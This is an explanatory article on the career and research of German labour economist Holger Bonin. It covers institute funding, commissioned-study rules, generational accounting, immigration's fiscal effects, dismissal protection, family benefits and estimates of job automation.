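# Holger Bonin: career and research of a German labour economist

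## Education, posts and advisory roles

Holger Bonin (born 24 September 1968) is a German economist who works on labour markets, social policy and long-run public finances. Since July 2023 he has been scientific director of the Institute for Advanced Studies (IHS) in Vienna, which does economic and social research and publishes forecasts for Austria. Before that he spent more than two decades at German research institutes that earn part of their income from research commissioned by governments.

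The IHS (2023) introduced Bonin to the press as a labour economist with a background in public finance whose work is strongly applied. Much of it is policy evaluation, which means estimating a measure's effect by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. Ministries need such estimates to defend a benefit or decide whether to change it. Bonin led two large evaluations in Germany, one of the benefits for married couples and families and the other of the measures for integrating refugees. According to the IHS's *Curriculum Vitae* of Bonin, the daily newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* placed him 31st overall and ninth for policy in its 2018 ranking of economists by influence.

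### From Kiel to Vienna

Bonin received a diploma in quantitative economics, comparable to a master's degree, from the University of Kiel in 1995. He then worked for five years at the University of Freiburg's institute for public finance. He wrote his doctoral thesis there under the economist Bernd Raffelhüschen on generational accounting, a method for calculating how much each birth cohort will pay the state, net of benefits, over the rest of its life under current policy. Springer published his book *Generational accounting* in 2001. The German National Library catalogues it as a Freiburg dissertation of 2000, but Bonin's CV dates the doctorate to 2001.

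In 2000 he moved to the Institute of Labor Economics (IZA) in Bonn, which has a worldwide network of labour economists. From 2003 he was deputy director of its programme for evaluating labour-market policy. In these years the German government overhauled unemployment benefits and job placement through the Hartz reforms. One of his papers with Hilmar Schneider compared how well subsidised training worked before and after the reforms.

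He left Bonn in 2007 for the German Institute for Economic Research (DIW) in Berlin, where he was interim head of the department for innovation, industry and services. Later that year he moved to the Mannheim institute ZEW, now called the Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research. He headed its department for labour markets, personnel management and social policy until 2016, and while there he co-wrote the 2015 study that estimated how many German jobs could be automated. In 2012 the University of Kassel appointed him to a chair in economics with a focus on labour markets and social security, which he held alongside his institute posts until he left for Vienna.

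Bonin returned to IZA as research director in July 2016, when the institute was headed by Schneider, his earlier co-author. Thomas Dohmen, a behavioural economist at the University of Bonn, joined as a second research director on 1 September 2017. IZA announced that Bonin would continue to coordinate policy research and advice, the area that dealt with ministries, while Dohmen, who kept his university chair, would advise on strategy, mentor junior researchers and have more time for his own work. Both men had worked at IZA between 2003 and 2007, and they had published together on how attitudes to risk affect people's choice of occupation and willingness to migrate.

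On 1 July 2023 he took over the IHS from Klaus Neusser, who had run it on an interim basis since May 2022.

### How the institutes earn their money

ZEW, IZA and the IHS have all combined academic research with advice to policymakers, but they have financed this work in different ways and so have depended on their clients to different degrees.

ZEW, founded in 1990, is a non-profit company and a member of the Leibniz Association, a group of German research institutes that the federal and state governments fund jointly. At the end of 2025 it had 182 employees, 108 of them scientists, and its budget for that year was 22.06 million euros. Institutional funding, which is not tied to particular studies, covered 65% of the budget. Another 32% came from third parties and other earnings, and federal ministries supplied half of the third-party money. Project money from the ministries was therefore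 roughly a sixth of the budget in 2025, nine years after Bonin left.

The IHS relies more on outside projects. It puts the basic subsidy at about 51% of its 2023 budget of 11.7 million euros. The subsidy comes from the Austrian finance ministry, the central bank, the Economic Chamber (the statutory body that represents Austrian businesses) and the University of Vienna. Third-party funding, which includes research grants and work for clients, made up over 48%. Even the basic subsidy is not entirely neutral, because the finance ministry and the Economic Chamber are parties to many of the debates on which the IHS comments.

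The Deutsche Post Foundation set up IZA in 1998 and was its sole shareholder, according to IZA's *Neuordnung der Forschungsinstitute der Deutsche Post Stiftung* (2023). The foundation was funded by DHL Group, the former Deutsche Post. With this support, IZA built a worldwide network of more than 2,000 research fellows and affiliates, published the largest series of discussion papers in labour economics and supplied analysis to the World Bank, the OECD and the European Commission. In its newsletter, IZA said that the foundation's money and IZA's own statutes secured its scientific independence.

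### Commissioned studies and independence from the client

A commissioned study is research that a ministry or other client orders and pays for, usually to inform a policy decision. The client and the institute agree on the research question, the procedure and how the results will be used. The researchers then collect and analyse the data and deliver a report, which the ministry or the institute often publishes in its own series.

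Bonin worked for the German labour ministry on coworking spaces, sovereign wealth funds, the self-employed, home working and the labour-market integration of refugees. He also worked for the economics ministry and for the Minimum Wage Commission, which recommends the level of the German minimum wage. The labour ministry commissioned seventeen of the nineteen reports and policy papers that his CV lists for 2021 and 2022.

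Bonin's commissioned work was heavily concentrated on one client, the labour ministry. A ministry can benefit from such a relationship without changing any estimates, because it chooses the research questions, may prefer not to publish inconvenient findings, and decides who gets the next contract. This does not show that the labour ministry influenced Bonin's results, and the titles of two of his publications suggest that it did not. In 2012 he called minijobs, a German form of low-paid employment with reduced social contributions, a step in the wrong direction. In 2020, the year of his studies for the Minimum Wage Commission, he and Nico Pestel wrote that the minimum wage still carried risks for employment.

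The institutes have responded to this concern with written rules, the most detailed of which are Austrian. In October 2020 the IHS and the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO) signed a memorandum containing fifteen principles. The national agency for research integrity (OeAWI) welcomed them in *Principles of research integrity for commissioned studies* (2020). Publication was the contentious issue. When the memorandum was updated, WIFO remarked that Austrians have repeatedly argued about whether institutes must publish taxpayer-funded studies.

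Five institutes have now signed the IHS's *Principles of Research Integrity for Commissioned Studies*, with Bonin signing for the IHS. They accept a commission only if they keep ultimate responsibility for the content of the results. They name all funders, disclose possible conflicts of interest, and store data and calculations so that others can retrace the work. They normally publish publicly financed studies. A client who wants an exception has to justify it when awarding the contract, and the institute keeps a record.

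The timing is arguably the best part of this rule. A ministry must ask for secrecy before the work begins, so it cannot bury a finished study merely because the result is unwelcome. Selective publicity is harder too, because anyone who presents findings at a press conference or in a press release must release the full study.

Enforcement is weaker. The commitment is voluntary, and each institute decides how to carry it out, although OeAWI can take up cases of suspected misconduct. The IHS defended the exceptions in an undated comment, *Transparency Rules Regarding Commissioned Studies*. It favoured publication as the default but warned that clients would not order some sensitive studies if publication were compulsory. This is plausible, but the IHS earns money from such orders, and its argument leaves open whether the public gains much from unpublished studies.

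The German institutes' rules deal less directly with the client. IZA expected its researchers to acknowledge their funding and to disclose paid relationships with any company or government body that might benefit from the findings. ZEW has guidelines on good scientific practice, which its two ombudspersons provide on request. Disclosure helps readers discount a result, but neither it nor the Austrian principles can change which questions a ministry leaves out.

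### The closure of IZA in Bonn

The Deutsche Post Foundation's patronage protected IZA from clients' influence. On 10 November 2023, a few months after Bonin left, IZA announced that the foundation was reorganising its research institutes and their funding (IZA 2023). The foundation merged a sister institute, the briq Institute on Behavior & Inequality, into IZA and closed IZA's Berlin office. IZA's chief executive, Simon Jäger, agreed to leave at the end of the year, and Armin Falk of briq took over on 1 January 2024.

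The new arrangement lasted two years. On 24 February 2025 the Deutsche Post Foundation announced in *Strategic Realignment of the Deutsche Post Stiftung* (2025) that it would close IZA on 31 December 2025. DHL Group had stopped funding the foundation, which now planned to focus on climate, nature and sustainability and to give grants instead of running institutes. A letter to IZA's network on the same day described a full-scale research institute as "not financially viable in the long term with the available funds".

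Klaus F. Zimmermann, IZA's founding director, thought a lack of money only partly explained the closure. In *IZA in Bonn is closing down by December 31, 2025! Some remarks*, Zimmermann (2025) blamed a decade of poor business decisions about direction, personnel and content, for which he held the foundation centrally responsible. That decade includes Bonin's seven years as research director, though Zimmermann named nobody and was comparing it with the years in which he had led the institute himself. The two explanations are compatible. The end of DHL's funding explains the shortage of money, but not why IZA lacked a second funder large enough to keep it open, or why the foundation chose to spend its remaining money on other subjects.

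On 20 August 2025 the IZA Network (2025) told its members that the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER), a public institute with about 200 staff, would take over the network from 1 January 2026. LISER continues the discussion papers, the summer school, the thematic workshops, a visiting programme and World of Labor, a website that summarises research for decision-makers. The two institutes did not promise to continue the policy research for German ministries, which Bonin had coordinated. The IZA@LISER Network now has over 2,000 scholars at more than 450 institutions, while the Bonn company is in liquidation.

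### Advisory bodies

Governments also appointed Bonin to expert bodies. The earliest of the three main ones prepared the expert opinion for the Second Gender Equality Report. The German parliament had asked for one such report per legislative period. The federal government appointed the commission on 24 April 2015 (Bundesregierung, 2017), although Bonin's CV lists him as serving from 2014. The commission's task was to examine turning points in life at which men's and women's prospects diverge, such as choosing an occupation, having a child or returning to work, and to propose concrete steps for each.

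The commission, led by the law professor Eva Kocher, worked until January 2017. It proposed that policy should enable both women and men to combine paid work with unpaid care throughout their lives. It found that 30 to 40% of women returning to work after a family break of at least three years found only jobs for which they were formally overqualified. The government praised the opinion and published it together with its own response, but added that where it did not comment on a recommendation, it was neither accepting nor rejecting it.

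From 2019 to 2022 Bonin sat on the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI). The federal government appoints its six professors, whose main duty, according to the University of Bremen, is to write a yearly report analysing and assessing the German innovation system. In 2022, when fuel prices were high, Bonin and the other members also published a policy brief on fuel subsidies. They urged the government not to treat relief for hard-pressed households and sustainable innovation as competing goals.

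Bonin's third role is also connected to the labour ministry. Since 2020 he has belonged to the expert board that provides outside expertise for the ministry's monitoring of skilled labour, which aims to identify shortages early. Two public bodies, the Institute for Employment Research and the vocational training institute BIBB, lead the group that produces the projections, and a private research company works with them, according to BIBB. The ministry commissions these forecasts, and the most recent medium-term one, published in *Fachkräftemonitoring für das BMAS* by Zika, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025), runs to 2029.

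## Generational accounting, pensions and immigration

Bonin began his career with generational accounting, the subject of his thesis, which looks much further ahead than a forecast of skilled labour. The American economists Alan Auerbach, Jagadeesh Gokhale and Laurence Kotlikoff introduced the method in 1991. They thought the annual budget deficit was a poor guide to which generations pay for the state and which benefit from it.

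Bonin and Patxot (2004), in *Generational Accounting as a Tool to Assess Fiscal Sustainability*, use the example of a new pension system to show that a government can shift burdens between generations without ever running a deficit. Suppose a government begins to pay pensions to the old out of contributions from the young. The budget balances every year, so the state takes on no debt. But the first pensioners receive money without having contributed, and later generations lose over their lifetimes if the interest rate is higher than the rate of population growth.

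### How the method works

The calculation starts with age profiles. For each tax and each benefit, analysts estimate from surveys and administrative records how much the average person of every age pays or receives. These estimates never add up exactly to the totals in the state's budget, so the analysts scale each profile to match. Next they project the population from assumptions about births, deaths and migration. They also project the profiles, usually by assuming that every payment grows at the same annual rate $g$ as productivity. The average 70-year-old in 2050 is thus assumed to receive today's average pension for that age, increased by $g$ each year until then. Finally, they discount future amounts, because a euro due in thirty years is worth less than a euro now.

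The generational account of a person born in year $k$ is then

$$GA_k=\sum_{i=t}^{k+D}\tau_{i,i-k}\,S_{i,i-k}\,(1+r)^{t-i}$$

Here $t$ is the base year, $i$ is each year from then on, and $D$ is the maximum age. The net tax $\tau_{i,i-k}$ is what a person aged $i-k$ pays in year $i$ minus the benefits they receive. $S_{i,i-k}$ is the probability that someone alive in the base year is still alive in year $i$, and $r$ is the discount rate. A person with a positive account will pay the state more than they get back.

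Suppose a hypothetical person is certain to live for three periods. She receives 10 net now, pays 30 in the next period and receives 25 in the last. At a discount rate of 25% per period, the 30 is worth 30/1.25 = 24 today and the 25 is worth 25/1.25² = 16. Her account is −10 + 24 − 16 = −2, a small net gain. Without discounting it would be −10 + 30 − 25 = −5, and at a rate of 50% about −1.1. The amounts are the same in each case, but a lower rate gives more weight to the benefit at the end of her life.

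Generational accounts of living people cover only the years from the base year onward. A pensioner's account is heavily negative because it leaves out the taxes paid over a whole working life, so comparing it with a 30-year-old's makes no sense.

To find out whether the state can keep its policy, analysts add up everyone's accounts, including those of people not yet born, and compare the total with what the state has to finance. The difference is the sustainability gap:

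$$SG_t=\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}G_i+B_t-\sum_{k=t-D}^{t}P_{t,t-k}\,GA_k-\sum_{k=t+1}^{\infty}P_{k,0}\,GA^{f}_k$$

$G_i$ is the present value of spending in year $i$ that the analysts have not assigned to anyone's account, such as defence spending. $B_t$ is government debt minus assets in the base year. $P_{t,t-k}$ is the number of people born in year $k$ and alive in year $t$, and $P_{k,0}$ is the number who will be born in a future year $k$. $GA^{f}_k$ is the account of one of these future people, starting at birth and also discounted to year $t$. The infinite sums are finite only if the discount rate exceeds the economy's growth rate. The state's budget constraint over all future years requires a gap of zero. If the gap is positive, some government will have to raise taxes, cut benefits or spend less on other things.

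Auerbach, Gokhale and Kotlikoff originally left the accounts of people already alive unchanged and divided the whole shortfall among people born later. They compared a future newborn's account with a present newborn's. In his thesis Bonin criticised this approach and used the sustainability gap, which Auerbach had proposed in 1997. One defect of the older measure is that the ratio between the two accounts becomes extremely large when the present newborn's account is close to zero, even if public finances are nearly sound.

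Bonin also made two additions of his own in the thesis. He calculated each cohort's share of general government spending separately, then subtracted the cohort's account from that share to get its deficit or surplus. He also converted the sustainability gap into the poll tax that would close it, an equal yearly amount per resident that rises only with incomes. Bonin and Patxot recommend the poll tax for comparing countries because it does not depend on the structure of their existing taxes, but note that it ignores differences in income.

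### The 2001 pension reform

In 2001 the German government promised to hold state pension contributions at around 20% of wages until 2020 and around 22% after 2030. It also promised to step in if the net pension of a standard pensioner, someone with 45 years of average earnings, fell below 67% of the average net wage. To keep these promises, it slowed the annual increase in pensions and subsidised voluntary private savings plans, known as Riester pensions after the minister responsible.

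In *Will it Last?* (2001), Bonin tested whether the government could keep both promises. He assumed 1.4 children per woman, net immigration of 200,000 people a year, real growth of 1.5% and unchanged unemployment. The contribution rate would then peak at about 23.3% around 2035, some two percentage points lower than under the old law but still above the target. The net pension level would fall below 63%. The government got close to 67% only by deducting workers' voluntary savings from their net wages, as if these were a tax. Bonin rejected this because people who save merely postpone their consumption.

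He also used generational accounts to calculate the internal rate of return each cohort would earn on its pension contributions. This is the discount rate at which a cohort's contributions are worth as much as its pensions. For people born in the decade after the reform, it would fall below 0.8% a year, probably much less than a safe investment would yield.

The private plans could make up for the lower state pension. If everyone saved the intended 4% of gross wages and the funds earned only 1% a year after inflation, the state and private pensions together would exceed 67% of net wages after 2025 and approach 71% after 2050. Bonin therefore wanted the government to commit to further cuts in state pensions after 2030. He thought the savings plans were over-regulated, because providers had to guarantee the contributions and pay an annuity for life, which would reduce returns.

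His case for deeper cuts depends on people saving. Bonin answered that anyone who knew about the cuts and still did not save must have been over-insured by the state. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that low earners might lack information about investments. His contribution forecast also depends on the labour market. Official projections assumed a steep fall in unemployment, and Bonin conceded that strong growth in insured employment could keep the contribution rate within the target. But if people lived longer than he assumed, the rate would eventually exceed 25%.

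### Immigration and ageing

Immigrants can reduce the sustainability gap by paying the government more than they cost it, and they and their children can also spread the gap over more taxpayers. In *Can Immigration Alleviate the Demographic Burden?* (2000), Bonin, Raffelhüschen and Walliser estimated both effects for Germany, with 1996 as the base year. They assumed that future immigrants would pay and receive the same amounts as foreign residents of the same age, and they charged each immigrant a full share of general government spending.

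On these assumptions, the average immigrant contributed 55,400 dollars net over the rest of their life. Foreign residents earned about a fifth less than natives over a working life, but immigrants arrived young, three quarters of them before age 28. Those who arrived at 30 contributed the most, 136,800 dollars net. Those who came as small children or after 45 cost the state more than they paid.

Without immigration, natives born after the base year would each have to pay 244,600 dollars in lifetime net taxes to balance the state's budget. With 200,000 immigrants a year, they would pay 176,400 dollars. In a third scenario, enough immigrants arrived after 2020 to stop the population from shrinking, with a peak of 622,000 a year, and the payment fell to 137,900 dollars. This still left a large imbalance, since natives born in 1996 faced only about 41,400 dollars.

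The result is sensitive to how quickly immigrants find their place in the labour market, as the authors' variations on the scenario with 200,000 immigrants show:

| Assumption about immigrants | Average net contribution per immigrant (dollars) | Saving per future native (dollars) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Like foreign residents from the start | 55,400 | 68,300 |
| Two years to catch up with foreign residents | 46,400 | 50,300 |
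| Ten years to catch up | 1,300 | 32,300 |
| Like natives from the start | 92,900 | 89,600 |

With a ten-year delay, immigrants barely covered their own costs, and future natives gained almost entirely because more people shared the bill. Bonin and colleagues had reason to take the slower cases seriously, because their data described guest workers whom Germany had recruited for jobs in the 1960s and 1970s, and by the 1990s it admitted hardly anyone for work. Selecting immigrants by age would have saved each future native only 3,000 dollars, since most immigrants were already young. They concluded that rapid integration into work mattered more.

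### The dispute with Hans-Werner Sinn

In *Der Beitrag von Ausländern und künftiger Zuwanderung zum deutschen Staatshaushalt*, published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, Bonin (2014) calculated that the 6.6 million residents without German citizenship paid on average 3,300 euros more in taxes and contributions in 2012 than they received in social transfers and education. The surplus totalled 22 billion euros. The corresponding figure for Germans was 4,000 euros per person, according to the foundation's *Steuer-Transfer-Bilanz für das Jahr 2012*. Over the rest of their lives, the foreign residents would pay 22,300 euros more per person than they received.

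These sums leave out general public spending, such as on defence and roads. Bonin included it in a further calculation, using the cohort balances from his thesis. Each foreigner then had a deficit of 79,100 euros over their remaining lifetime and each German a deficit of 3,100 euros. The sustainability gap came to almost 150% of GDP. The foundation emphasised the favourable figure, heading its foreword "Germany profits from immigration", and news sites reported that foreigners were bringing the country billions.

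Hans-Werner Sinn, then president of the ifo Institute in Munich, attacked this impression in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in December 2014. In the longer version of his article, *Ökonomische Effekte der Migration* (Sinn 2015), he accepted the 3,300 euros but subtracted 5,100 euros for each resident's equal share of general spending. This covered defence, infrastructure, courts, police and public administration, but not schools, which Bonin had already counted. By his calculation, the average foreigner cost the state 1,800 euros a year, or 1,450 euros without defence.

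Sinn argued that nearly all this spending rises with the population, because more residents need more judges, police officers and street cleaners. Otherwise, he reasoned, small countries would need larger states relative to their economies than big countries do, and they don't. He repeated the point in *Migration und Grenzkosten* (2015), a reply to a fact check by the magazine *Der Spiegel*. Bonin had himself charged immigrants a full share of general spending in 2000, so he could hardly object to the principle. Sinn acknowledged that Bonin's study openly reported the deficit of 79,100 euros. But Sinn was wrong to call this the cost over a migrant's whole life, because it excludes everything that foreigners had paid before 2012.

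The two annual figures are compatible but suit different questions. Bonin's 3,300 euros is a good answer to the belief that foreigners live at the expense of the welfare system, which two thirds of Germans held in a survey by the foundation. Sinn's figure shows whether foreigners pay for their full share of the state. But the same subtraction turns the average German's 4,000 euros into a deficit of 1,100 euros. Foreigners contributed 700 euros a year less than Germans on either count, so Sinn's negative result reveals little about foreigners in particular.

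It is even less useful for deciding whom Germany should admit. Sinn concluded that the welfare state was attracting the wrong migrants, and he called for a points system for economic migrants from outside the EU. An average over all resident foreigners cannot support that conclusion, because many of them came decades earlier or were born in Germany. But the two sides were closer on selection than the headlines suggested. According to the foreword to Bonin's study, 200,000 immigrants a year would reduce the fiscal burden on each resident by 100 to 300 euros annually if their qualifications were better than average. If 30% of them were highly qualified and only 20% had little schooling, the reduction would be 406 euros. Bonin later examined the long-term fiscal returns to future immigration in *Langfristige fiskalische Erträge künftiger Zuwanderung nach Deutschland* (2015), published in the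 policy journal *Wirtschaftsdienst*.

Sinn (2015) complained that some media had distorted his statements and Bonin's. Bonin (2016) wrote that Sinn had catered to people worried about migration with one of his catchy phrases. Other economists, including Brücker (2016) in *Ist Migration ein Verlustgeschäft für den Staat?*, doubted the calculation itself. Martin Werding co-wrote a 2001 ifo study that put the average migrant's annual cost at just over 700 euros. In *Migration und ihr Beitrag zum Staatshaushalt*, Werding (2025) warned that people often misunderstand such negative balances. Non-migrants have them too, and the calculations leave out both the effect of immigration on economic growth and the timing of its costs and benefits.

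### Objections to generational accounting

Economists have not agreed on the right discount rate. Future taxes and benefits are uncertain because governments can change them, so the interest rate on government bonds is not an obvious choice. When Bonin and colleagues varied the discount rate between 3% and 7% and the growth rate between 1% and 2%, immigration saved each future native between $52,600 and $132,400. Immigration helped in every case, so the direction of the result is much more reliable than its size.

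The uniform growth rate is also a simplification. Britain, for instance, linked minimum pensions to prices so that they would fall behind wages. Defenders of the method reply that no tax or benefit can grow faster or slower than the economy forever, because it would eventually take up the whole national product or shrink to nothing. That justifies the rule for the distant future, but older people's accounts depend mostly on the next twenty years.

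The American economist Peter Diamond criticised generational accounting for assuming that policy stays the same. A pay-as-you-go pension system must balance its budget, so contributions or pensions have to change as the population ages, whereas the accounts keep both at their present level apart from growth. Bonin and Patxot answer by comparing the accounts to life expectancy at birth, which demographers calculate from today's death rates and nobody takes as a forecast of how long a particular baby will live. In the same way, the accounts measure how far present policy is from being affordable. This is a good defence of the sustainability gap, but it does not cover predictions like the one in the Bertelsmann foreword that foreigners "will" pay 22,300 euros more than they receive.

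People also respond to policy by working or saving more or less, but generational accounts leave this out. Börstinghaus and Hirte, in *Generational Accounting versus Computable General Equilibrium* (2001), compared the method with a model that includes such responses. The accounts gave a poor indication of which generations gained and lost from a German income tax reform, but a good one for a pension reform, except for younger cohorts. Bonin and Patxot attribute much of the failure to an unequal comparison, because the model assumed that another tax would rise at once to pay for the income tax cut, while the accounts assumed that future generations would pay for it. They nevertheless recommend using both methods together.

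The business cycle causes a more practical problem. In a boom the state collects more tax and pays fewer benefits, so an analyst who starts from a boom year projects those conditions forward indefinitely. For example, in *Der Finanzierungsbeitrag der Ausländer zu den deutschen Staatsfinanzen*, Bonin found that foreigners produced a surplus of 2,000 euros per head in 2004. The surplus had risen to 3,300 euros by 2012, a rise the Bertelsmann foreword attributed to lower unemployment. The lifetime figures in the 2014 study started from 2012, a good year.

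Some analysts let the economy return to normal during the projection, but they have to assume the path it takes. Bonin and Patxot instead proposed replacing the actual budget totals in the base year with cyclically adjusted ones, such as those the European Commission estimates, and applied this method to Spain. They developed the subject with Souto in *Cyclically Neutral Generational Accounting*, which the IHS lists as a 2014 article in *Fiscal Studies*. The adjustment removes the arbitrary influence of the base year's place in the business cycle, but it makes the accounts depend on an estimate of what the budget would have been in a normal year.

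## Research on job protection, family policy and automation

Much of Bonin's labour-market research studied how people change their behaviour, which generational accounts assume is constant. He looked first at employers subject to dismissal law and later at parents deciding how many hours to work. In 2015 he estimated how many German jobs machines could do.

### Dismissal protection in small establishments

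Germany's Protection Against Dismissal Act lets employers dismiss a worker only for incapacity, misconduct or redundancy, and in a redundancy they must use social criteria to choose whom to dismiss. Many disputes end with a severance payment. The smallest establishments are exempt. The size limit was five employees until October 1996, when Helmut Kohl's government raised it to ten. Gerhard Schröder's government restored the old limit in January 1999 and raised it to ten again in January 2004.

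These reversals created something close to an experiment. Establishments with six to ten employees gained the exemption in 1996 and lost it in 1999, while the law never changed for those with 21 to 30. Bauer, Bender and Bonin (2004) compared the two groups in *Dismissal Protection and Worker Flows in Small Establishments*. Economic theory treats dismissal protection as a tax on firing. Employers who face it dismiss fewer people in a slump, but they also hire fewer in a boom because they may have to dismiss the new workers later. The effect on the number of jobs is unclear, but fewer people should join and leave. Turnover in the smaller establishments should therefore have risen after 1996 and fallen after 1999.

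The data came from the notices that employers must send to the social insurance agencies whenever a job begins or ends. The authors drew 5% samples of West German establishments with fewer than 30 employees in March 1995, 1997 and 1999, and counted everyone who joined or left in the following twelve months. Each sample contained between 53,000 and 55,000 establishments. They then used a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one:

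$$\delta=\left(Y^{6-10}_{1997}-Y^{6-10}_{1995}\right)-\left(Y^{21-30}_{1997}-Y^{21-30}_{1995}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is the number of hirings per 100 employees. It fell by 0.85 in the smaller establishments and by 1.19 in the larger ones, so the exemption appears to have added about 0.3 hirings. Adjusting for industry, region, wages and workforce composition changed the estimate to −2.4, with a 95% margin of error of about ±5. The estimates for departures and for the 1999 reversal were also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

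They concluded that dismissal law had no substantial effect on turnover in small establishments. This is a fair reading, but a modest effect, such as two extra hirings per 100 employees, would still be within the margin of error. An earlier comparison of exempt and protected establishments in the same year had shown higher turnover in the exempt ones. They put little weight on that result because it depended on how they modelled the ordinary relationship between establishment size and turnover.

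Bauer and colleagues suggested that employers reacted so little because many workers leave voluntarily, which makes protection less costly than it seems. Employers can also vary working hours, use fixed-term contracts or choose recruits more carefully. The 1996 reform was a weak test of dismissals because existing staff kept their protection for three years. The study also left out establishments that closed during the year and could not count those that never opened because of fear of dismissal costs. Bauer, Bender and Bonin (2007) reached the same conclusion in the version published in *Economica*.

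### Family benefits and working hours

Researchers can rarely find such a comparison group for family benefits, because almost every family entitled to child benefit receives it. In 2009 the German family and finance ministries commissioned an evaluation of all benefits for married couples and families, which cost the state about 200 billion euros a year, according to ZEW. Bonin, Clauss and colleagues (2013) used behavioural microsimulation to evaluate the most important benefits in *Evaluation zentraler ehe- und familienbezogener Leistungen in Deutschland*. This method calculates how a change in taxes or benefits would affect each sampled household's income, then predicts how its members would change their working hours.

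The researchers first calculated how much disposable income each household in the Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running German survey, would have if its adults worked 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 hours a week. A couple has 36 possible combinations. The calculation includes taxes, social contributions, benefits and childcare costs.

Next comes behaviour. The model assumes that households value both income and time away from paid work, and that they choose the combination they like best. The researchers estimated how much weight different kinds of household give to each, so that the model reproduced the hours people actually worked as closely as possible. The probability that a couple chooses combination $j$ is

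$$P_j=\frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{36}e^{V_k}}$$

where $V_j$ is the value of that combination as far as the model can explain it. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a mother has only two options, part-time work with a value of 1.0 and full-time work with a value of 0.6. The model gives her a 40% chance of working full time. If a tax cut raises the value of full-time work to 0.8, the chance rises to 45%.

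Finally, the researchers estimated a benefit's effect by removing it from the model, keeping the rest of the tax and benefit system the same, and calculating how much incomes and hours changed.

In *Zur Effizienz der ehe- und familienbezogenen Leistungen in Deutschland*, Bonin, Schnabel and Stichnoth (2014) put the direct cost of child benefit at just over 36 billion euros a year. Its net cost was much lower, because without it the state would have to spend about 11 billion more on other support, such as basic income support. Child benefit did not raise the incomes of the poorest families, because their basic income support fell by the same amount. Smaller, targeted benefits reduced poverty more per euro. The child supplement, a payment to parents on low earnings, kept 144,000 families off basic income support, though many of them were only slightly better off as a result.

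Joint taxation was less successful. Germany taxes married couples as if each spouse earned half of their combined income, which lowers the couple's total tax but raises the rate on the lower earner's wages. In the model, wives worked considerably less as a result. ZEW advised against raising child benefit and suggested replacing joint taxation with a version that limits how much income one spouse can transfer to the other for tax purposes.

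Bonin and his co-authors found that joint taxation reduced wives' work much less when they compared it with this limited version instead of fully separate taxation. Their model left out how working now affects a later career, and they assumed that a lack of childcare never kept anyone from taking a job. They also reported that shifting 100 million euros from the tax deduction for childcare to the child supplement would reduce mothers' employment by 907,000 full-time equivalents. That figure cannot be right, because it would mean one job lost for every 110 euros shifted. They probably used the wrong unit.

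### The Frey–Osborne method

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford published *The Future of Employment*, which put 47% of US employees in occupations at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. Many people took this to mean that almost half of all workers could lose their jobs. The German labour ministry commissioned ZEW to apply the study to Germany, and Bonin, Gregory and Zierahn delivered the result, *Übertragung der Studie von Frey/Osborne (2013) auf Deutschland*, in April 2015.

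Frey and Osborne used descriptions of 702 occupations from a US government database. At a workshop in Oxford, robotics experts judged whether existing technology could do the work of particular occupations, given clearly specified tasks and enough data. Frey and Osborne kept the 70 occupations about which the experts were sure and labelled each as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted these labels from nine job characteristics. These characteristics represented three kinds of work they expected to remain difficult to automate: handling objects in complex surroundings, creative work, and social tasks such as negotiating or caring for people. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of the other 632 occupations could be automated.

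The automation probability is the chance that experts would judge a job automatable, not a forecast that the job will disappear. The 47% figure is the share of employees in occupations with a probability above 70%, not an average probability. It therefore includes everyone in an occupation at 71% but no one in an occupation at 69%.

### From 42% to 12%

Bonin and colleagues first assigned German occupations the automation probabilities of their American counterparts. Where a German occupation matched several American ones, they divided its workers evenly among them. On this occupation-based estimate, 42% of German employees worked in high-risk occupations.

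The estimate assumes that all bookkeepers do the same work, whether in Mannheim or Chicago. The OECD's survey of adult skills, PIAAC, also asks people what tasks they do, and their answers differ widely within occupations. Among German respondents, occupational group accounted for only 18% of the variation in how much people taught others and 4% of the variation in how much they planned other people's work. These groups are broad, however, so some of the variation within them is between distinct occupations.

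For their task-based estimate, the authors used the American PIAAC data to find out how the Frey–Osborne probabilities varied with workers' tasks and personal characteristics. They then applied the same equation to each worker in both countries:

$$\hat p_i=G(x_i\hat\beta)$$

Here $x_i$ describes worker $i$, $\hat\beta$ contains the estimated coefficients, and $G$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. PIAAC groups occupations broadly, so a worker could belong to any of several Frey–Osborne occupations, each with its own probability. The researchers first gave these candidates equal weight. They then estimated the equation, shifted weight towards the candidates that best fitted its predictions, and repeated both steps until the weights settled.

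Only 12% of German workers and 9% of American workers now had a probability of automation above 70%. Bonin and his co-authors thought the American figure might be lower because Americans more often taught, gave presentations and planned other people's work.

For example, two accounts clerks, Anna and Jonas, might work in an occupation with a 90% probability of automation. Anna enters invoices all day. Jonas enters invoices too, but he also trains new colleagues and plans the team's work. An occupation-based estimate gives both 90%, so both count as high-risk. A task-based estimate might give Anna 80% and Jonas 50%, so only Anna would count as high-risk.

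The probability fell steeply with education and pay. It averaged 80% for Germans with at most primary education and 18% for those with a doctorate. It was 61% for the lowest-paid tenth and 20% for the best-paid tenth. But education and income were among the characteristics in the equation, so these differences do not come from tasks alone.

### Does the lower figure hold up?

The statistical model probably explains part of the fall from 42% to 12%. Bonin and colleagues found no clear relationship between tasks and automation probability in their data, and inferred that people in supposedly risky occupations also do work that is hard to automate. But a model of this kind also pulls its predictions towards the average when the information about workers is a poor guide to their probabilities. Suppose half of all workers have a true probability of 90% and the other half 10%. If the survey answers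 don't help distinguish the two groups, the best prediction is 50% for everyone. The share above 70% then drops from half to zero, although nobody's job has changed. The task-based estimates did cluster in the middle, which is consistent with this effect.

The estimated weights also raise doubts. The authors named exchanging information and negotiating as tasks that go with a lower probability of automation, but in their results exchanging information went with a higher probability and negotiating made no significant difference. The equation gave a woman a lower probability than a man with the same tasks, education and pay, which is hard to defend in a measure of what machines can do. Frey and Osborne had used tasks too, but only as averages for each occupation, so they did not have this problem.

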